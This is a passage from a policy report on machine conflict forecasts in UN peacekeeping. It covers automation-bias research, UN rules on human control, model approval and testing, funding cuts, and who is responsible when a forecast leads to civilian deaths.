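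Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, also note that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs prompted users to think critically and check the output independently. The evidence therefore gives limited support to Marwala's claim about deference. His argument about accountability is stronger and doesn't depend on that claim, because officials can't properly challenge or defend a forecast if they don't know the reasons for it.

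A statement of confidence can also mislead. The cadets switched almost twice as often when the aid was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, although the researchers had made both kinds of aid right equally often. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of good judgement. It was a sensible response to what the cadets had been told, but the label carried no information about accuracy. In the larger survey, the label had little effect on people who distrusted AI in general. A mission should check how often its "high confidence" forecasts come true before printing that label beside them, because some officers can be expected to act on it.

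Another proposal is to have officers commit to a judgement before they see the forecast. All participants in the two aircraft experiments did this, so we can't tell from either whether it helps. A test would need a second group that saw the advice before judging.

An officer who estimates the risk before seeing the forecast has to think about the evidence, and the model's number can't influence that estimate. But people may also defend an answer once they have given it, which would reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. Judging first also takes time, especially if an officer has to rank twenty villages. Either way, it gives the mission a record of what the officer thought beforehand, and without that record nobody can tell whether the officer relied on the forecast or already agreed with it.

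### What field conditions add

The aircraft experiments are the closest of these studies to a military decision, but they differ from patrol planning in almost every practical respect:

| | Aircraft experiments | Patrol planning |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 7 or 10 seconds for the first answer | Hours or days |
| Evidence | One picture | Reports, telephone calls and past patrols, some of them missing or false |
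| Advice | Friendly or enemy | A probability for a place and period |
| How often the advice is right | Half the time | Most warnings may be false alarms |
| Who decides | One person alone | Several people of different ranks |
| Feedback | Immediate in practice rounds | Late, unclear or absent |
| Cost of an error | None | Possible deaths among civilians or soldiers |

People in the large survey switched more often in the harder rounds. That fits the idea that pressure increases reliance, but less of the aircraft was visible in those rounds, so it was reasonable to rely more on the advice. Time pressure is different for patrol planners, who rarely have to answer within seconds but may have one afternoon to check twenty districts. They may check the first few carefully and accept the forecasts for the rest.

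None of the participants in the aircraft study had to contradict a superior. In a mission, a junior analyst may doubt a forecast that the force commander has already mentioned in a meeting, and rejecting it would also mean disagreeing with the commander. An experienced officer could also dismiss a forecast when nobody below felt able to defend it. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures can also require staff to rely on a system more than its accuracy warrants. Training individuals would not fix that, because the organisation would have made the error. Kahn and colleagues suggest laboratory experiments with teams.

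Fear of blame could make officers more or less likely to act on a warning. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are equally bad. This would favour ignoring a warning, and it matches what peacekeepers told UN evaluators about penalties for using force. But a commander who ignores a logged warning also risks blame if an attack follows, which may encourage token patrols. An online survey can't test either effect because respondents face no consequences for their choices.

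The biggest difference between these experiments and peacekeeping may be how rarely officers get feedback. The participants learned how good they were at the task within minutes. An officer in one district sees too few attacks to judge a model, and patrols that deter attacks make good warnings look like false alarms. The officer may therefore dismiss a useful forecast.

Feedback about quiet districts creates the opposite danger, that staff will trust the model too much. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. Because attacks are rare, a model that gives no warning for a district will be right nearly every time. If a district stays off the list for a year and has no attacks, staff could stop asking about it and be less prepared to question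 the model when it misses an attack.

### Testing serving peacekeepers

None of these experiments used serving peacekeepers. The cadets were future officers from one country, and the UNDP experts in Afghanistan helped to build a model. Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, which would mean that no earlier experiment had tested peacekeepers for it. They call for studies of non-commissioned officers and of officers later in their careers, who may respond differently from 22-year-old students at an academy that teaches AI.

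A trial with peacekeepers would not have to be very large. Half the officers could judge each village before seeing the forecast, and the other half could see the forecast first. If judging first cut the acceptance of wrong forecasts from 18 percent to 8 percent, the same gap as between the public and the cadets, researchers would need about 175 wrong forecasts in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If each officer saw six wrong forecasts, each group would need about 30 officers. The real number would be higher, because decisions by the same officer tend to be similar.

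National peacekeeping centres could run the trial while they prepare contingents for deployment, using old incident records with the names and places changed. Most of the forecasts would have to be right, or the officers would soon learn to reject them all. The records should include some villages that the model rated as safe even though a liaison assistant had reported armed men nearby. The researchers could count how many officers sent a patrol to those villages without a warning from the model.

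## United Nations rules on human control and the loss of field staff

UN rules can give an officer the authority to overrule a forecast, but the officer also needs to know the district to do it well. That knowledge comes mostly from bases, patrols and local contacts. In April 2026 the Security Council heard that missions had closed bases and had less air support.

### Whom the rules bind

The broadest rules are the Principles for the Ethical Use of AI, which the UN system's Chief Executives Board adopted in 2022. *Leveraging new technologies to enhance effectiveness and efficiency of peace operations* (2025), a Challenges Forum background paper co-written by former UN official Dirk Druet, describes the principles, the Secretariat's data protection policy and the UN's Responsible Technology Playbook as a strong framework for using digital technology in line with human rights. But it calls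 the means of applying them, such as impact assessments and accountability mechanisms, "nascent". A force commander who received a machine forecast today might therefore find nobody responsible for checking it against the principles.

The Chief Executives Board consists of the heads of UN organisations. Troop-contributing governments have no seat on it, so the principles presumably guide UN organisations and their staff, not a defence ministry that builds a tool for its own soldiers.

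The 2021 *Strategy for the Digital Transformation of UN Peacekeeping* is closer to missions' daily work. Three departments at UN headquarters wrote it, and the Department of Peace Operations set up a team to carry it out. According to Albrecht's *Predictive Technologies in Conflict Prevention* (2023), the strategy accepts that digital information can help prevent conflict but warns of a high risk of "collective data harms", such as breaches of confidentiality and surveillance of people's behaviour. It also raises questions about consent, sovereignty and biased algorithms, and stresses a do-no-harm approach. That approach is hard to apply to patrols, because sending soldiers to one village can leave another exposed. A strategy like this mainly directs the departments that wrote it. It is not an order to contingents, though it may shape what missions buy and how their staff handle data.

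The UN also has a policy on peacekeeping intelligence, its term for the information that missions gather and analyse for their own decisions. A forecast in the JMAC's weekly threat assessment would clearly count as peacekeeping intelligence. It is less clear when a forecast on a contingent's national computer would count, and neither Albrecht nor the Challenges Forum considers contingents that bring their own tools.

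A defence ministry could email its battalion commander a weekly map of likely attacks. Soldiers under UN command may not take instructions from home, but a map is not an instruction. If the map showed a high risk of attack at the battalion's next destination, the battalion commander could object to the move on other grounds and never mention the map. The force commander would then be negotiating over an objection based on a forecast that nobody at headquarters had seen.

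A state could instead give its forecasts to the JMAC, whose analysts could compare them with other evidence. The state would still own the model, and Albrecht points out that software owners can learn about an organisation from how it uses their product. A government that ran the mission's forecasting tool might see which districts worried the mission most.

A disclosure rule would deal with much of this. Contingents could consult any forecast they liked, but if one influenced their response to a task, they would have to give the mission a copy and name its source. The UN could include the rule in the written assurances it seeks from governments before their troops deploy.

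### Albrecht's proposal for approval before use

Above all, Albrecht recommends that the UN test predictive models in a safe and controlled setting before missions use them widely. He suggests that the UN Futures Lab or the departments responsible for political affairs and peace operations do the testing. A model that passed would receive approval, with guidance on its use, much as medical innovations do. Without such a process, he argues, some peacekeepers will avoid useful tools out of caution and others may use harmful ones without realising it.

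Reviewers could start by examining the categories in the data. Albrecht quotes earlier research by Druet on SAGE in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the mission simplified its data entry form by putting many Mayi-Mayi groups, which are local militias, into one category. A model trained on those records might link an attack in the north with one in the south and predict a campaign by a single armed group that doesn't exist. Reviewers who looked only at the model's overall accuracy could easily miss this error.

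Albrecht also describes three gaps between predictions and the people they affect. One is the prediction gap, a term he takes from the researcher Rainer Mühlhoff, which arises because a forecast about one group relies mostly on data about others. Herders in a peaceful district might face more checkpoints because herders elsewhere have fought with farmers. Another is the temporal gap, which arises because intervention burdens people now, while its benefits are only projected. This gap is narrower for a forecast of next week than for one of next year.

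The uncertainty gap is less convincing. Albrecht argues that predictive models rest on deterministic assumptions, which leave little room for human choice. But a forecast of 20 percent does not indicate whether an attack is already determined, and it allows for four cases in five in which people do something else. The danger is that an officer will treat the 20 percent as a certainty, which guidance on using forecasts could address directly.

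A controlled trial might run for months without anyone acting on the forecasts. In a hypothetical mission with 200 districts and four attacks a week, there would be 104 attacks in six months. If the model forecast 75 percent of them, reviewers could be fairly confident that its true recall was between about 67 and 83 percent. In a single sector with 20 districts and about ten attacks, the range would be from roughly 50 to 100 percent. Both ranges would be wider if attacks came in clusters, so one sector's results would not be enough to approve the model.

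If reviewers in such a trial keep the forecasts sealed so that patrols don't affect the results, a village might suffer a massacre that the model had predicted. Passing on the most serious warnings would protect people, but reviewers would lose some of the cases they most need to study. They could reduce this ethical problem by first testing the model on old records, then running a short sealed trial, and agreeing beforehand which warnings they would release.

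The comparison with medicine is also limited because a drug stays the same after approval, whereas developers retrain a forecasting model and the conflict keeps changing. An approval should therefore specify the mission, the type of violence and the forecast period. It should expire after a fixed time, or sooner if the mission closes many of the bases that supply its records. The department that runs the missions could host the trial, but it would be under pressure to save money, so a separate body should make the final decision.

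### The review of peace operations

In the Pact for the Future, member states asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to review all forms of UN peace operations. His report is dated 22 July 2026 and sets out 15 priorities, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *UN peace operations review may struggle to deliver for Africa*. He presented it to the General Assembly on 26 August.

The United Nations' *Briefing by the Secretary-General to the Member States* says that the report offers both "recommendations and commitments". A UN News article, republished as Global Issues' *UN peace operations work to create, preserve peace* (2026), says that the report calls for stronger data and threat analysis, lighter and more mobile missions, and technology to counter drones and disinformation. The proposals closest to forecasting are general, and stronger threat analysis could equally mean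 a machine-learning model or more analysts.

Guterres told the Assembly that missions must close their gaps in technology and capability, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing by the Secretary-General*. He mentioned AI only in connection with autonomous weapons and did not mention forecasts. He proposed consultations among the Security Council, host states, troop and police contributors and the Secretariat, which would be a suitable place to agree on rules for national forecasting tools.

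Morocco replied for the Non-Aligned Movement, whose members supply most UN peacekeepers. It said the movement took note of the report's recommendations and commitments and was studying them, but it stopped well short of agreeing to them. Morocco also insisted on the consent of the parties, impartiality and limits on the use of force. A forecast that the host government's own soldiers were likely to attack civilians could strain that government's consent.

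### The Security Council's debate on 24 November

Latvia, which held the Council's presidency in November 2026, organised a debate on resolving conflicts during rapid technological change. Guterres said that AI could improve missions' situational awareness and operational planning, and that faster analysis could help protect civilians, according to Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons* (2026). Much of his speech dealt with weapons and disinformation.

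States supported early warning with different reservations. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam ready to join UN member states in responsible use* (2026) reports that Vietnam wanted the UN to use more technology for early warning, situational assessment and decision support, but only as a support tool. Vietnam called for meaningful human control, risk assessment and transparency, above all for systems tied to decisions on the use of force. A forecast that guides a patrol is a borderline case, since the patrol may have to use force when it arrives.

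India, one of the largest troop contributors, said that AI tools could help the UN anticipate crises. According to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026), India also wanted respect for sovereignty and warned that incomplete or manipulated data could undermine decisions. In the Security Council's AI debate in September 2025, Singapore's foreign minister said that predictive analytics would help identify potential hotspots and patrol routes, according to a United Nations transcript.

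Statements in an open debate do not oblige missions to use forecasts or to limit their use. The Council's new informal expert group on technology, peace and security was the more concrete step. UN News reports in Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) that the group first met on 18 November.

### Obstacles inside the Council

The expert group may fill one of five gaps that New York University's Center on International Cooperation had identified two months earlier. The center's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) argues that the Council often discusses AI but has no systematic way to draw on expertise about it. At the November debate, members heard from the president of the Red Cross, the International Peace Institute's research director and a Microsoft vice-president, according to ABC Color's *Guterres exige control humano sobre la IA* (2026). A standing group could follow up such a briefing,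 for example by asking how often a mission's forecasts had been right.

Another gap is that the Council does not consistently consider AI when it discusses particular countries. Those discussions matter most for forecasting because the Council sets each mission's mandate in them. Members renewing a mandate could ask questions that they cannot answer in a general debate on AI: which forecasts the mission receives, who checks them and how many attacks came without a warning.

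Two of the other gaps concern who is responsible for harm involving AI and when such harm counts as a threat to peace under the UN Charter. The last gap is that the Council lags behind the wider UN system in using AI for its own work, including peace operations. The Center considers a new formal body unrealistic because the permanent members do not agree enough to create one. It recommends adapting existing tools instead, and an informal expert group fits that approach.

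But expertise would not make the Council act on a warning. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), which previews the Council's work, says that members have long failed to put their commitment to early warning into practice. The Center's second report, *Turning Warnings into Action, and Action into Peace* (2026), draws on a conference held in June in Stockholm and online. It discusses what trust, accountability and political will people need before they act on warnings, and whom early-warning systems serve and belong to. One of its authors works for VIEWS, which builds conflict forecasts.

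Ownership can affect whether people keep reporting threats. A villager who reports armed men may reasonably stop if the mission uses the report to improve a model but never calls back.

### Closed bases and missing money

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counted just under 79,000 international personnel in peace operations at the end of 2025, the lowest number in at least 25 years. The count, reported in The Straits Times' *Global tension, funding woes threaten peacekeeping missions*, covers both UN and non-UN operations. In September 2025, UN peacekeeping chief Jean-Pierre Lacroix reported more than 60,000 peacekeepers in 11 UN missions, according to a United Nations press release.

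Neither total shows how many of the people missions have lost could correct a forecast. Community liaison assistants are recruited locally, so SIPRI's count of international personnel would not reflect their loss.

SIPRI also found that states had not paid $2 billion, more than a third, of the $5.6 billion they had pledged for UN-led operations in 2024–25. Guterres's review reports cuts of nearly half a billion dollars for peacekeeping and $96.3 million for special political missions, which are civilian. Adding these figures together could count the same shortfall twice, because a budget cut may reflect unpaid contributions.

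Lacroix and several force commanders told the Council in April 2026 that closed bases and reduced air support had weakened situational awareness and early warning, "creating blind spots, limiting proactive intervention and timely deployment to hotspots", according to allAfrica. Lacroix said that missions were using drones and satellite imagery, but that "technology alone is not a solution" and missions also needed enough trained people.

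In the Central African Republic, security had improved in several regions after the December 2025 elections. But armed groups were still attacking people in parts of the north-east and south-east, and fighters were crossing the border from Sudan. A model trained on older records would have little data on these fighters, so the mission would need recent reports from the border. A shortage of money was already limiting the mission's ability to respond.

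In Abyei, the force commander said that stability depended on constant patrols and contact with local communities. Drone warfare had forced his mission to abandon key positions, including a logistics base. The records from Abyei's calmer years come from a period with patrols, so a model trained on them could underestimate the danger once the patrols stop.

### Whether forecasts can make up for the losses

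Forecasts are in one respect more useful when patrols are scarce, because a mission that cannot visit every dangerous village has to rank them. The Challenges Forum expects that budget pressure may lead the UN to expand digital tools faster to save money.

The number of patrols is only one of the things a mission loses, however. Consider again the mission with 200 areas, eight attacks in a week and a model that flags 20 areas, six of which are among the eight. Analysts telephone contacts in the flagged areas and rule out eight false alarms, and commanders then choose at random among the remaining 12. In this invented example, the mission loses half its patrols, then half its contacts, and finally some of the records behind the model:

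| Situation | Attacked areas among the 20 flagged | False alarms that analysts rule out | Patrols | Attacked areas reached on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cuts | 6 | 8 | 10 | 5.0 |
| Half the patrols gone | 6 | 8 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Half the contacts gone as well | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1.9 |
| A weaker model as well | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1.3 |

The patrols now reach about a quarter as many attacked areas as before. Most of the fall comes from losing patrols, but the weaker model and the missing contacts halve the number of attacked areas that the remaining patrols reach. The degraded forecast is still worth having, because five patrols sent at random among all 200 areas would reach only 0.2 attacked areas on average, but nobody should use it to justify further cuts.

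A mission might not notice the model getting worse. Suppose a district has 12 attacks in a year and staff at the local base record nine of them. After the base closes, attacks rise to 16 a year, but the mission records only four. The database would show a fall of more than half when attacks had actually risen by a third. A model that relies on recent records would lower its estimate for the district, and an official could cite both the records and the forecast as evidence that closing the base had done no harm.

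To prevent this, the mission should record how closely it is watching each district, including patrols, flights, working telephones and the date any base closed. Analysts could then treat a drop in reports after a closure as missing information. They should also compare the mission's model with a public one that does not depend on its patrols, such as VIEWS. If the public forecast for a district rises while the mission's own falls, the mission should send someone to check.

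Other sources can replace some of the lost reports. The Challenges Forum describes Unite Wave, a UN platform that transcribes, translates and analyses radio broadcasts for missions in the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Lebanon. Missions have also mapped displacement from floods in South Sudan and the resulting violence. These tools can cover places where a mission no longer has a base, though broadcasters may also lack staff in remote villages.

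Social media is a poorer substitute. Albrecht notes that people in conflict areas often lack internet access and that use varies between groups. He quotes Druet's conclusion that few, if any, social media tools can make predictions precise enough for peacekeepers to act on. Two UN tools, Qatalog and Sparrow, only monitor current and past trends and do not attempt predictions. Qatalog follows public radio and Twitter in 39 languages, and Sparrow separates automated posts on Twitter from genuine political speech.

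Analysts can ask a liaison assistant questions, which they cannot do with any of these sources. An analyst who hears a threat on the radio may still need to know whether the speaker has any fighters, and whether people in the next village took the threat seriously. Cutting the staff who can find this out saves money in the current budget, but rebuilding their contacts could take years.

### Who is responsible when civilians die

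Guterres told the Council in November that "the answer must never be 'the algorithm did it'". He was warning against using AI to evade responsibility for civilian deaths and violations of international law in war. The principle is also useful in peacekeeping, where a mission could offer the same excuse after a failed patrol, but it does not specify which people are responsible.

Suppose a commander has one platoon and two villages to protect. The platoon is in the first village, where the chance of an attack this week is 5 percent. A forecast puts the chance in the second village at 30 percent, and the commander has no better information. She moves the platoon there. The second village stays quiet, and attackers kill six people in the first.

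If the two risks are independent and the villages are otherwise alike, she made the right decision. By moving the platoon, she accepted a 3.5 percent chance of an attack only on the village she left, compared with a 28.5 percent chance of an attack only on the other village if she had kept the platoon in place. An inquiry that started from the six deaths could easily blame her for taking the smaller risk.

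The judgement changes if the 30 percent was unsound and she could have known it. If an analyst had told her on Monday that two records of the same raid had raised the estimate, she ignored a specific warning about the forecast. If the analyst noticed the duplicate but told nobody, much of the responsibility lies with the analyst. If headquarters had approved the model for monthly forecasts and somebody relabelled the output as weekly, the commander may have had no way to know. The person who changed the label and the official who allowed it should answer for the error.

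Now suppose she rejects the forecast, keeps the platoon where it is, and attackers kill people in the second village. The attack alone does not prove her wrong, so the inquiry should examine why she rejected the forecast. A liaison assistant might have told her that the armed group had left the area. If the assistant was usually reliable and she had no time to check further, her decision was reasonable.

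She may also have had no real choice. If the only road was flooded and the helicopters were grounded for lack of money, the inquiry should ask who cut the flights and whether they knew the consequences. If her government refused to let the platoon move, it shares the responsibility. The UN can ask a government to replace an officer, but a soldier's own country decides whether to prosecute. If she had the means to respond, knew of no contrary evidence and did not read the forecast, she has little defence.

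An inquiry should judge commanders by what they knew and what they could have found out in the time available, whether they followed the forecast or rejected it. If the mission investigates only rejected warnings, commanders will learn that agreeing with the model is safer for their careers. The mission should also review a random sample of decisions from quiet weeks, so that it does not judge commanders only on the few decisions that preceded a disaster.

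Albrecht lists the legal and political risks of foreknowledge among the open questions about predictive tools. A model that covers every district produces an estimate before every attack, even if that estimate is only 1 percent. After a massacre, a critic could find that figure and claim that the mission had known. An agreed threshold would clarify which forecasts counted as warnings, but officials who feared blame might set it so high that the mission would rarely have to respond.

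### The records an inquiry would need

To judge these cases fairly, investigators would have to reconstruct what people knew before the attack. Memory is unreliable for this, because a commander who knows the outcome may sincerely remember having had doubts. A mission should therefore keep these records from the start:

| What investigators would ask | What the mission should keep |
|---|---|
| What did the commander see, and when? | A copy of the forecast as it appeared on the page or screen, with the time she received it |
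| Did the evidence support the estimate? | The version of the model and a copy of the data it used that day |
| What else did the mission know? | Calls, patrol reports and messages from liaison assistants, with the time of each |
| Could anyone have responded? | The patrols, vehicles, fuel and aircraft available that day |
| Why did the commander follow or reject the forecast? | Her own estimate before she saw it, and the reason she gave at the time |
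| Who else influenced the decision? | Orders, objections, contact with capitals and any forecast from a national tool |
| What happened afterwards? | The patrol's route and times, and the outcome in every flagged area, with or without a patrol |

Staff correct SAGE entries as new information arrives, so a database that looks accurate in June may have contained a serious error in March. Without a copy of the March data, investigators could blame a commander for trusting a forecast whose errors became apparent only after later corrections. The copy would contain sensitive reports, so the mission would have to restrict access to protect informants.

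The records also have to remain available after the people who made them leave. Contingents rotate, and a mission may close before an inquiry begins, as the one in Mali did in 2023. UN headquarters should therefore hold a second copy. If a contingent used its own state's tool, some of the evidence may be on a national server that UN investigators cannot search, which is another reason to require a copy at the time of the decision.

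Keeping these records can take little time because software can save the forecast and the data automatically. Checking the forecast takes longer. If an analyst spends half an hour on each of 20 flagged areas every week, that takes ten hours, not counting any time spent on areas the model did not flag. A mission that has lost its analysts and local contacts could still keep a complete log, but most of the reasons recorded in it would come from the model.
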